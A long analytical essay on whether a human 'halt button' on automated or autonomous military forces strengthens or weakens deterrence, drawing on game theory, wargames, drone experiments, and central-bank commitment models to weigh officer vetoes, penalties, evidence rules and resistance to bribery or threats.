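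Pauly explains this with the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a government's threat more believable also make the target doubt that it will be spared if it complies. If a state moves an army to its neighbour's border, for example, the neighbour may believe the threat but conclude that the state will invade even if it complies. Pauly had applied the idea to the nuclear negotiations with Iran in a 2024 article, which Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* summarises.

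A target can have good reasons to expect punishment even after it complies. It may face several demands, and meeting one leaves the others in place. Several governments may be threatening it, and satisfying one won't restrain the rest. Complying may also reveal something, such as a secret laboratory, that leads to new threats. Pauly therefore advises governments to attach a separate punishment to each demand, control any partner who might punish the target regardless, and show the target what they already know.

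Iraq is one of the four countries whose nuclear programmes Pauly studies. In the 1990s its minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq could go from meeting 20 per cent of their demands to 70 per cent and get no credit. He said that whether or not Iraq complied, "We do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote this complaint in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in 2003 that the United States had refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. A ruler who expects an invasion to remove him whether or not he cooperates has little reason to do so.

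The Iraqi case is less clear, because there is some evidence that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the Americans, so he may have doubted the threat as well as the assurance. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and received them before dismantling his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which probably made it harder to give a convincing assurance of this kind again.

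These are cases of compellence. Schelling thought assurance came more easily in deterrence, because a state that is leaving its adversary alone is already showing that it can do so. But deterrence can also fail for lack of assurance. In 1950 the United States tried to keep China out of the Korean War. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, the American advance across the 38th parallel convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable, and he then dismissed American promises of restraint.

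### What false alarms do to a threat

An automated force can undermine A's assurance even if A's leaders don't want to attack anyone. If the force might fire at B by mistake, B can't make itself safe by behaving well.

Attacking is still worth (1 − *p*) − *p*X to B, where *p* is the probability of retaliation and X is B's loss from it. But if the force also fires by mistake with probability *m*, holding back is worth −*m*X instead of zero. Holding back is better when

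*p* > (1 + *m*X) / (1 + X).

If X is 9 and the force never fires by mistake, any probability of retaliation above 10 per cent deters B, as before. A needs a probability above 19 per cent if the force has a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake, and above 55 per cent if that chance is 50 per cent.

A halt lowers both *p* and *m*, so it could either weaken or strengthen deterrence. In the example with four holders, they together let 81 per cent of genuine responses and 6 per cent of false ones go ahead. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, attacking leaves B 8.1 worse off than holding back without a halt and 7.1 worse off with one, so the halt weakens deterrence, though by less than the fall in credibility suggests. If the chance of a false alarm is 50 per cent, the difference is 4.5 without the halt and 6.9 with it, so the halt strengthens deterrence.

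In this example, the halt strengthens deterrence only if a false alarm is more than about 22 per cent likely. That is a high risk for a single crisis, and a government with such unreliable sensors should not automate anything. But B will act on its own estimate of the risk, which may be much higher than A's. British respondents in Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey did expect more accidents from an automated launch system.

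### An experiment about China's promises

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans to test how much assurances matter. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if refused. Experts in the scenario take this to mean provocations against American forces in the area.

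The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in.

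| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | Belief in China's assurance (0 to 4) | Willingness to resist (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the assurance dilemma predicts, greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable. Restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, so in this scenario China gained more from having kept its word than from being stronger.

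The effects are modest, and the respondents were ordinary citizens reading a story, but the result is some evidence against the view that restraint always looks like weakness. However, China had shown restraint only after Vietnam made a deal. If Vietnam had defied a Chinese threat and suffered nothing, respondents would probably have drawn a different conclusion.

A's officers can use a halt button to spare B when it has done nothing, or to let B get away with an attack. B can't learn which they intend just from knowing that the button exists.

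### Harm that has to end

Compellence through continuing harm, such as a blockade, works only if the coercer can stop the harm. If A's automated boats would go on sinking B's ships even after B met A's demands, B might as well keep its fleet at sea and fight.

A's leaders therefore need to be able to halt the machines when they choose. The machines are unlikely to detect by themselves that B has given in. RAND's report on deterrence and thinking machines warns that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals between adversaries, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a ship that turns round might be surrendering or fetching reinforcements.

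The number of holders also affects whether B gives in. If any one of twelve officers can end the blockade, B may hold out in the hope of persuading one of them. If all twelve must agree, B has to worry that they won't, even after it complies. If each officer would independently agree with a probability of 90 per cent, all twelve would agree only 28 per cent of the time, so B could not count on compliance to end the blockade. A would do better to let the person who negotiates with B also control the halt.

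The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained an automatic punishment with a similar flaw. As *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes, any participant could start a countdown by reporting that Iran had seriously failed to keep its side of the deal. United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that resolution, one government could start the punishment and prevent all the others from stopping it. This made the threat of sanctions very credible, but Iran had to trust every government that could use it.

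### Fear of being struck first

In another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first to save himself. The householder may realise the burglar is thinking this, which gives the householder a reason to shoot, and the burglar may realise that too.

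Two governments can frighten each other in the same way. B fears that A's automated force will strike, so it prepares to strike before it loses its own missiles. A's sensors detect the preparations, and A gets ready to fire. B sees this and becomes more frightened.

An example with invented numbers shows how the fear builds up. Suppose that in a crisis each side has a 10 per cent chance of striking first for reasons of its own, such as a false alarm. Suppose also that fear increases each side's chance of striking by half the chance it sees of the other side striking. Each side's chance rises to 15 per cent, then to 17.5 per cent as it takes account of the other's increase, and settles at 20 per cent.

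Now A adds a halt that catches most false alarms, which cuts its own 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and B knows about it. A's chance of striking first settles at about 9 per cent, and B's falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, although B itself has not changed. The effect is larger when the two sides fear each other more. If fear adds four-fifths of the other side's chance, both start at 50 per cent, and A's halt lowers B's chance to about 32 per cent.

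A's ability to halt its forces eases only B's fear of an attack caused by accident or panic. If B thinks that A's leaders want to attack, knowing they can stop won't reassure it much.

A's visible ability to stop its force might even make B more eager to strike first. If B could destroy that force in ten minutes, and A's officers would spend those ten minutes checking their screens, the halt gives B a better chance of avoiding retaliation. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a 1985 American government definition that covers this danger. Under it, weapons are destabilising if they add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack in a crisis, and above all to attack quickly, before anyone has had time to collect information and think. A halt gives A time to think, but A can safely use that time only if its force would survive an attack.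 The Soviet designers of Perimeter were trying to let their leaders wait in this way.

### Machines that react to machines

Altmann and Sauer worry that fighting could start before either government has made a decision. They imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by dodging or by firing before it is destroyed. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by an enemy drone, could start a battle.

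Neither side could test beforehand how the two sides' programs would react to each other, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer point out that such interactions already cause trouble among civilian programs. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

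During the flash crash of 2010, "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading on the stock market and kept the losses from spreading further. But a stock exchange can stop everyone at once, and no authority can do that to two hostile armed forces. If one side pauses its swarm while the other side's keeps firing, the first side may lose its swarm.

Past false alarms did not lead to war partly because people had minutes or hours to check them. If an officer needs ten seconds to understand an alarm and the swarms react to each other every half a second, the swarms will have reacted twenty times before he tries to stop them.

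Armed forces also have a strong reason to leave the officer out. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except in things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. But he added that the United States might face a competitor that was "more willing to delegate authority to machines", and would then have to decide how to compete. A visible halt could help if it made B less anxious to speed up its own weapons, but it could also persuade B that B had found an advantage.

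Altmann and Sauer conclude that governments should ban autonomous weapons. Governments have since built many of them, so a more modest agreement may be more useful. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modeled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. If A and B both promised to pause their swarms after an unexplained clash, neither would have to stop alone.

### RAND's game in East Asia

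RAND explored some of these dangers in a wargame it published in 2020, which was designed to find out whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong says the players started from a future in which China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems.

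The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but this made little difference because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on it. To show determination, the United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, but China only watched.

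China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the Americans and Japanese sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones.

Nobody had died until the United States and Japan decided they had had enough and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. Wong recalls that these first human deaths "really raised the temperature". China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

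RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong says that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The sequence of moves only partly supports this. China's AI certainly puzzled the Americans, but the American and Japanese players brought on the missile attack by deciding to sink a crewed submarine, and they seem to have had time to consider that decision. The players got into trouble because each side took its own attacks on machines less seriously than the other side did.

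The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines at risk. China relied more on AI to decide and put more people at risk. In RAND's analysis, the American and Japanese arrangement is less likely to lead to escalation, but it left them reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. This supports the worry that an adversary will push harder against a side it expects to be careful. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2's opponents also pushed harder when they expected it to be careful, until it surprised them.

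The game had no second version with weapons that were slower or easier to stop, so it can't show whether a halt would have helped. Different players might also have ignored the cargo ship or attacked the carriers on the first day.

### Easier to stop, easier to start

A government that can call its force back may send it out more often, because leaders will take more chances when a mistake is less serious. For example, American presidents could send bombers up on a doubtful warning because they could recall them.

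Research on drones offers a partial test, because drones also make a clash less serious. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the drone's lack of a crew explained the difference.

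He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing a planning staff at an American air operations centre. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

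None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, the chance that those three would be the teams without drones was 1 in 35. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", while an army colonel on one of the other teams announced that the gloves were off.

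Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so the deaths probably don't explain the whole difference.

The drone teams still wanted to respond. One player warned that the "adversary will take advantage if we don't do anything", and the teams proposed protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. They had reason to worry, as Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a drone in the first place. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes a talk in which he called this kind of effect a moral hazard and said he expected drones to make conflicts more frequent but usually less intense.

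A halt could have the same result. Suppose that A's force has a 5 per cent chance of starting an unwanted war each time A sends it out, and that a halt reduces this to 1 per cent. If A then sends it out twice as often, the total risk is about 2 per cent, and A is still much safer. If A sends it out six times as often, the total risk is nearly 6 per cent, and A would have been safer without the halt, because fear of a war would have kept it from using the force so often.

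Nobody has measured how much more often governments deploy a force because they can stop it. A sixfold increase seems unlikely for nuclear weapons, since a government deploying them has concerns other than how well it can stop them. It seems more plausible for small drones on a disputed border.

### Making restraint believable

B may accept that A can stop its force but doubt that A would want to. Patell and Guest, of GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, study an extreme form of this problem. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. A has the same difficulty in proving that it means no harm, though Patell and Guest are not writing about stop buttons.

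An aggressive government wants to look peaceful until it is ready to attack. It will therefore make even expensive reassuring gestures if the expense is the same whether or not it attacks later, so B learns little from them. A promise is informative only if breaking it would hurt A enough. If A could gain 50 from a surprise attack, it must stand to lose at least 50 by breaking its word. Public embarrassment may not be enough, since voters don't always mind when their government deceives an enemy.

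Patell and Guest also warn that intentions change. B might rightly trust A's present leaders, but it can't know who will be in charge of the force in five years. A halt has the same weakness, because the twelve officers who reassure B today will retire and A can replace them with whomever it likes.

They suggest some stronger measures, which they admit are speculative and far from anything governments would now accept. A state could keep valuable computer chips in another country, which would destroy them if the state attacked first. It could arrange for some of its important systems to shut down automatically if it launched a first strike. Or it could build what the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields", weapons that can fire only after they detect aggression by the other side.

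An active shield would be very useful to A because it would remove the assurance dilemma, at least in theory, by separating assurance from the power to stop. B would not have to fear a deliberate first strike, since the weapons could not carry one out. A could also deny its officers any way to halt the weapons, so B could not hope that they would let an attack go unpunished.

In practice, this arrangement would depend on the sensors. A could feed them false signs of an attack to unlock its own weapons, and B could try to hide a real attack from them. A false alarm would also unlock the weapons with nobody able to stop them, so A would still want a way to halt them in that case.

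A limit on where the weapons can go would be simpler, because a machine can determine its own position much more easily than who started a war. If A's drones shut down whenever they crossed the border, B would have little reason to fear a surprise attack from them. This limit would suit a force that defends A's coast, but not one meant to retaliate against B's territory.

B would also have to believe that A was following whatever restriction it had adopted. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled one by only a single checkbox in its software. The two look the same from outside, no government wants to let an enemy inspect its code, and A could change the setting back minutes after inspectors left. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons keep secure records of their operators' actions, which outsiders could examine after a suspicious incident.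 B could learn from these records that A's officers had stopped the force in the past, but it would also learn how often the force had needed stopping.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which B is merely unsure of A, because B doesn't need complete reassurance to stay at peace. Suppose B's loss would be 4 if it struck first, 10 if it were struck first, and zero if there were peace. B should strike only if it thinks A is more than 40 per cent likely to strike. A halt that B can only half believe in would keep B from attacking if it lowered B's estimate from 45 per cent to 35.

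## Can a halt catch mistakes without weakening the threat?

A could let foreign observers watch an exercise in which an officer stops the force, which would show B that the halt works. To frighten B, A would have to show that nobody could stop the force. No exercise can show that, because if the force ignored a stop signal, the observers would learn only that the signal had failed that day.

### Why A can't prove that it has no switch

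An adversary has good reasons to doubt a government that says it has handed nuclear launch to a machine. The government won't let outsiders inspect its code, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders hate giving up personal control over important decisions. And if automation makes threats more effective, a government can get that benefit without risking a malfunction by pretending to have automated.

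They were discussing whether an automated system exists. A hidden switch is probably even harder to rule out, because A might need only a few lines of code and one trusted official to add it. Building an automated force takes many people, and B's spies might find one who talks.

Revealing the evidence could also hurt A. To show that no radio signal can stop its missiles, A would have to let B examine the receivers and their software, and B might then learn how to jam or deceive the receivers. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could hack an automated system to prevent retaliation, so A might be worse off after an honest inspection than if B had stayed in doubt.

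A can still make its claim more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest testing the system, making public statements that would embarrass the leaders if they were lying, and sending private messages to the target. B may also find the claim more plausible if A is losing a war and ready to gamble, or if A is an autocracy known to distrust its own armed forces. But an autocrat who takes a switch away from his officers may well keep one for himself.

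### Does a little doubt destroy a commitment?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even a slight chance of error.

We can apply his reasoning to the halt. Suppose A decides whether to remove its halt, and B's spies then report what A did. Removing the halt lowers A's payoff by an average of 1 because of false alarms, whatever B does. The other numbers come from the earlier game, and this version leaves out B's own risk from false alarms.

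| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the halt | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −4, B gets 3 |
| A removes the halt | A gets −1, B gets 0 | A gets −11, B gets −10 |

If the spies are always right, A removes the halt. B then holds back, and A gets −1 instead of the −4 it would get by keeping the halt.

Suppose B's spies are wrong one time in a hundred. If B is certain that A has removed its halt, it will dismiss a report of a halt as one of the spies' errors and hold back. But then A would do better to secretly keep the halt and get 0. B can work this out, so it can't be certain that A has removed the halt. If each side has to settle on one plan, the only stable outcome is that A keeps its halt and B attacks regardless of what its spies report.

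Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. If both sides may choose at random, the example has another stable outcome, in which A removes its halt about 97 per cent of the time. B holds back when its spies report no halt, and attacks about a quarter of the time when they report one. A's average payoff is about −1.03, so the spies' errors lower it only slightly.

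A similar problem arises if B has to pay its spies. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the first move can make that move as useless as an unseen one, because B won't pay to learn what it thinks it already knows. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think the pessimistic results require unrealistic certainty. If B has any doubt about A's preferences, beliefs or rationality, it has a reason to look at what A has done, and A can then influence B by committing itself. This is convincing, because no government knows from reasoning alone what its adversary has done with a secret weapon.

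In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's result on students in Berlin, who played a business game for money. The leader chose between two moves, one of which paid off only if the follower knew about it and adapted to it. The follower then received a message about the leader's choice. The message was always right in one version of the game, wrong 1 per cent of the time in another, and wrong 10 per cent of the time in a third. The students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a message would be wrong.

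With 1 per cent errors, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with 10 per cent errors, it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. Followers mostly believed the messages and adapted to them, and the leaders learned to rely on this.

So honest mistakes don't seem to ruin a commitment, at least among students who know how common the mistakes are and can practise. But the experiment is weak evidence about bluffing, because the leaders couldn't tamper with the messages, whereas A can plant false documents and stage a misleading test.

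A might do better to commit itself in ways that B can observe. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies cases in which an attacker can see some parts of a defender's behaviour but not others. For example, B could use satellites to see A take down the radio masts that would carry a stop order, but not to see A delete a line of code.

### Would B assume that there is a halt anyway?

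If A can't prove that it has no halt, it may lose little by admitting that it has one, but only if the officers would probably let the retaliation go ahead.

Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A has a hidden halt, even if A denies it, and that A would certainly retaliate without one. If B also expects officers with a halt to let 40 per cent of genuine responses go ahead, it puts the chance of retaliation at 52 per cent when A denies having a halt and 40 per cent when A admits it. Both figures are far above the 10 per cent that was enough to deter B in the earlier example.

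After a small attack that is clearly over, the officers might let only 2 per cent of responses go ahead. B then puts the chance of a response at nearly 22 per cent if A denies having a halt, but at only 2 per cent if A admits having one. The denial deters B, although B thinks it is probably a lie. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a claim of automation can make an adversary consider backing down even if the adversary doesn't fully believe it.

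A can't count on this, because B knows that A is tempted to lie. If B became 95 per cent sure of a hidden halt, its estimate after a denial would fall to about 7 per cent, and it would attack. A's later threats would also be less credible if B caught it lying.

Admitting to the halt could even make A's threat more credible if B had imagined an easier one. B might suspect, for example, that A's president can call off the retaliation by telephone. If A shows that officers can stop the force only under strict conditions, B may decide that retaliation is more likely than it thought. But A then has to convince B that it has no second, easier halt.

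### Putting a price on stopping

A can also let its officers stop the force but make them worse off if they do. Economists have studied this kind of commitment in bargaining and monetary policy.

In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers make demands, and each then learns privately how much he would lose by backing down. Suppose both demand 60 out of 100, and each has an even chance of finding that this loss would exceed the 40 he could still get. One time in four, neither backs down and both get nothing. A penalty for stopping could therefore strengthen A's threat if B had none, but if B also punished its officers for backing down, the two sides might easily deadlock.

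The penalty for changing one's mind may also grow over time. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) lets players change their plans as often as they like but penalizes them for each change. Players become committed when the penalty gets too large, even though none of them starts with a special power to commit. A could switch off its force on a quiet day with little embarrassment, but doing so an hour after B's ultimatum might end the career of A's president.

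The monetary models address A's problem more directly. A government may promise low inflation, then let prices rise to create jobs once firms and workers have agreed on wages. Workers who expect this ask for higher wages from the start. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker may do too little in a deep recession.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule the central banker if it accepted a penalty for doing so. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, explain that the bank then responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. The government would accept the penalty in a severe recession but not in a mild one, so the banker gives way only when the recession is severe. The best penalty is somewhere between zero and one so large that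 it rules out overruling him. With no penalty, the government would interfere all the time and nobody would believe its promise, but if overruling him were impossible, the country would be stuck with his policy in a disaster.

The same reasoning applies to a halt. In the earlier game, stopping a genuine retaliation reduces A's losses by 6. Suppose that stopping a mistaken one reduces them by 10, because B would have hit back. An officer who cares only about A's losses will stop the force in both cases.

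Suppose A punishes anyone who stops the force, and the officer minds this as much as a loss of 8 to his country. He lets the force fire if he is sure the attack is real, since the penalty of 8 outweighs the 6 that stopping would save. He stops it if he is sure the alarm is false. If he is unsure, he stops it when he thinks the alarm is more likely false than real. He would always stop the force if the penalty were below 6, and never if it were above 10.

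How hard A should make it to stop its forces depends on its circumstances. In the model in *Optimal commitment in an open economy*, a government should commit itself more firmly when it has more trouble being believed, and less firmly when the economy suffers larger shocks. By analogy, A should make stopping harder if B is convinced that A's officers are soft, and easier if A's sensors are unreliable.

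Evidence for this reasoning is limited even in economics. In the paper's test of its predictions on nineteen industrial countries, only one of the six factors was statistically significant. But Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions, which fits the idea that a firm commitment does harm in an emergency.

### Where the comparison fails

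B may disguise its attack as a technical fault to get the force stopped, whereas a central bank facing a recession has no such deception to deal with. If the disguise works, even an officer who would be punished for stopping the force will stop it.

A central banker who sees that the government is about to overrule him can also change his policy first. A's machine will not adjust in this way unless somebody has programmed it to. And central banks act often enough for the public to learn how they behave, whereas A's officers may never face a real attack.

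The penalty also deters officers only if they expect somebody to be left to impose it. An officer who expects his capital to be in ruins by the evening won't worry about a court martial. But the penalty is most useful to A after a small attack, when officers are most tempted to stop and the courts can still try them.

Leaders may not want a heavy penalty for halting retaliation. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that policymakers avoid strong commitments largely because the penalty for breaking them is so heavy. A president who might one day have to stop the retaliation himself has the same reason to keep the penalty low.

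### Punishing only the wrong stops

A fixed penalty has a serious flaw, because it also punishes an officer who saves his country from a false alarm. Suppose he cares only half as much about A's losses as he should. Stopping a mistaken strike is then worth 5 to him, so a penalty of 8 keeps him from stopping the strike even when he knows the alarm is false.

A could instead investigate afterwards and punish the officer who stopped the force only if the attack was real. A penalty of 16 imposed this way has the same effect on the dutiful officer as the fixed penalty of 8, and he still stops the force when an alarm is more likely false than real. The less dutiful officer now stops it when he thinks the alarm is at least 72 per cent likely to be false. A needs a reliable record of who stopped the force and what that person knew at the time, or it may blame the officer for a faulty sensor.

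Publishing the rule and the results of each investigation might help convince B that officers can't halt the forces just because they lose their nerve. But if A published the officers' names beforehand, B would know whom to threaten. A could keep the names secret until the investigation was over.

### Evidence, pauses and joint decisions

A can also limit what the officers can do. Suppose each of twelve nervous officers would independently try to stop 20 per cent of genuine responses and 50 per cent of false ones. The table compares four rules for these officers.

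| Rule | Genuine responses that go ahead | False responses that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer can cancel for any reason | 7% | less than 0.1% |
| Three officers must agree to cancel | 56% | 2% |
| Any one can pause; a senior panel must confirm the cancellation | 91% | 5% |
| Any one can cancel, but only if a second sensor network reports no attack | 98% | 5% |

The last two rows use more invented figures. The panel confirms the cancellation of 10 per cent of the genuine responses that reach it and 95 per cent of the false ones. The second network wrongly reports no attack in 2 per cent of real attacks, and correctly reports none in 95 per cent of false alarms. If A's main sensors have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm while the threat lasts, either rule leaves about a 0.5 per cent chance of firing by mistake, which is below the 1 per cent limit in the earlier example.

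Requiring three officers to agree makes stopping harder without punishing anyone. *Supermajority voting rules* makes a similar point about monetary policy, where a well-chosen supermajority can make a committee behave like the ideal conservative banker because it favours the status quo. In A's force, the status quo is to let the response go ahead.

A pause helps because the panel has time to learn more than the first officer knew. If it learned nothing and decided by tossing a coin, only 53 per cent of genuine responses would go ahead, along with half of the false ones. The force also has to survive the delay. If B had a 30 per cent chance of destroying it during the pause, about two-thirds of genuine responses would go ahead. The response should resume if the panel is dead or can't be reached. Each alarm should allow only one pause, or a stubborn officer could cancel the response by pausing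 it repeatedly.

The evidence rule does best in the table, but only because the second network is so accurate and fails independently of the first. If a shared fault made both networks report an attack in half of all false alarms, half of the false responses would go ahead, and the chance of firing by mistake would rise to 5 per cent. To make a shared fault less likely, A might use satellites for one network and ground sensors that detect explosions for the other.

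A also has to decide beforehand what happens if the second network goes silent. If silence counts as evidence that there is no attack, B can escape retaliation by destroying the network. If it doesn't, the officers can't stop the response to a false alarm while the network is broken. A sensible rule would probably let them stop it only if the network is working and reports no attack. This protects the threat but somewhat raises the risk of accidents.

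Settling this in advance matters for A. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that the ability to commit to a way of treating evidence can be valuable when the evidence is imperfect. If A's officers could choose their standard of proof after an attack, those who feared a larger war might doubt every report.

### Bribes and threats

An adversary could also try to influence the officers. Suppose B has a 5 per cent chance of successfully bribing or frightening any given officer. If only one officer can stop the force, B has a 5 per cent chance of success. If any one of twelve can, B has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one who will give in. If three of the twelve must agree, its chance falls to about 2 per cent. Giving every officer a separate terminal may help hackers in a similar way, because each terminal is another way in.

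The 2 per cent figure depends on one officer's weakness not affecting the others. The jury-bribing case of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa suggests it might. According to testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Hoffa seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who thinks his vote won't change the result may sell it cheaply, and an officer who believes three colleagues have already agreed to stop the force may likewise think his own decision won't matter.

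In theory, B might not have to pay at all. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows how an outsider can manipulate a committee's vote at no cost, for example by promising each member a fortune if that member's vote is decisive. If everybody goes along, nobody's vote is decisive, and the outsider keeps the money. This looks much harder to do with an armed force than with a committee, because B would have to make the offer secretly to several officers, any of whom might report it.

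Threats are easier to deliver, because B could reach all twelve officers at once by announcing that it will destroy the rest of A's cities unless somebody stops the retaliation. In the model of *A Capture Theory of Committees*, an outsider prefers threats to bribes because it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. In that model, larger committees help, and so does shielding the members from outsiders, as courts do when they isolate a jury. But a larger group is safer only if its members decide together, because if any one of them can stop the force, B just has to frighten the most timid.

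These results come from models of committees, and military officers may be harder to corrupt than those models assume. But A can reduce the danger without relying on the officers' character. If the stop button works only when the second network reports no attack, a frightened officer can't stop the forces for B during a detected attack. B would then do better to attack or deceive the network, or to threaten the president in the hope that he has another switch.
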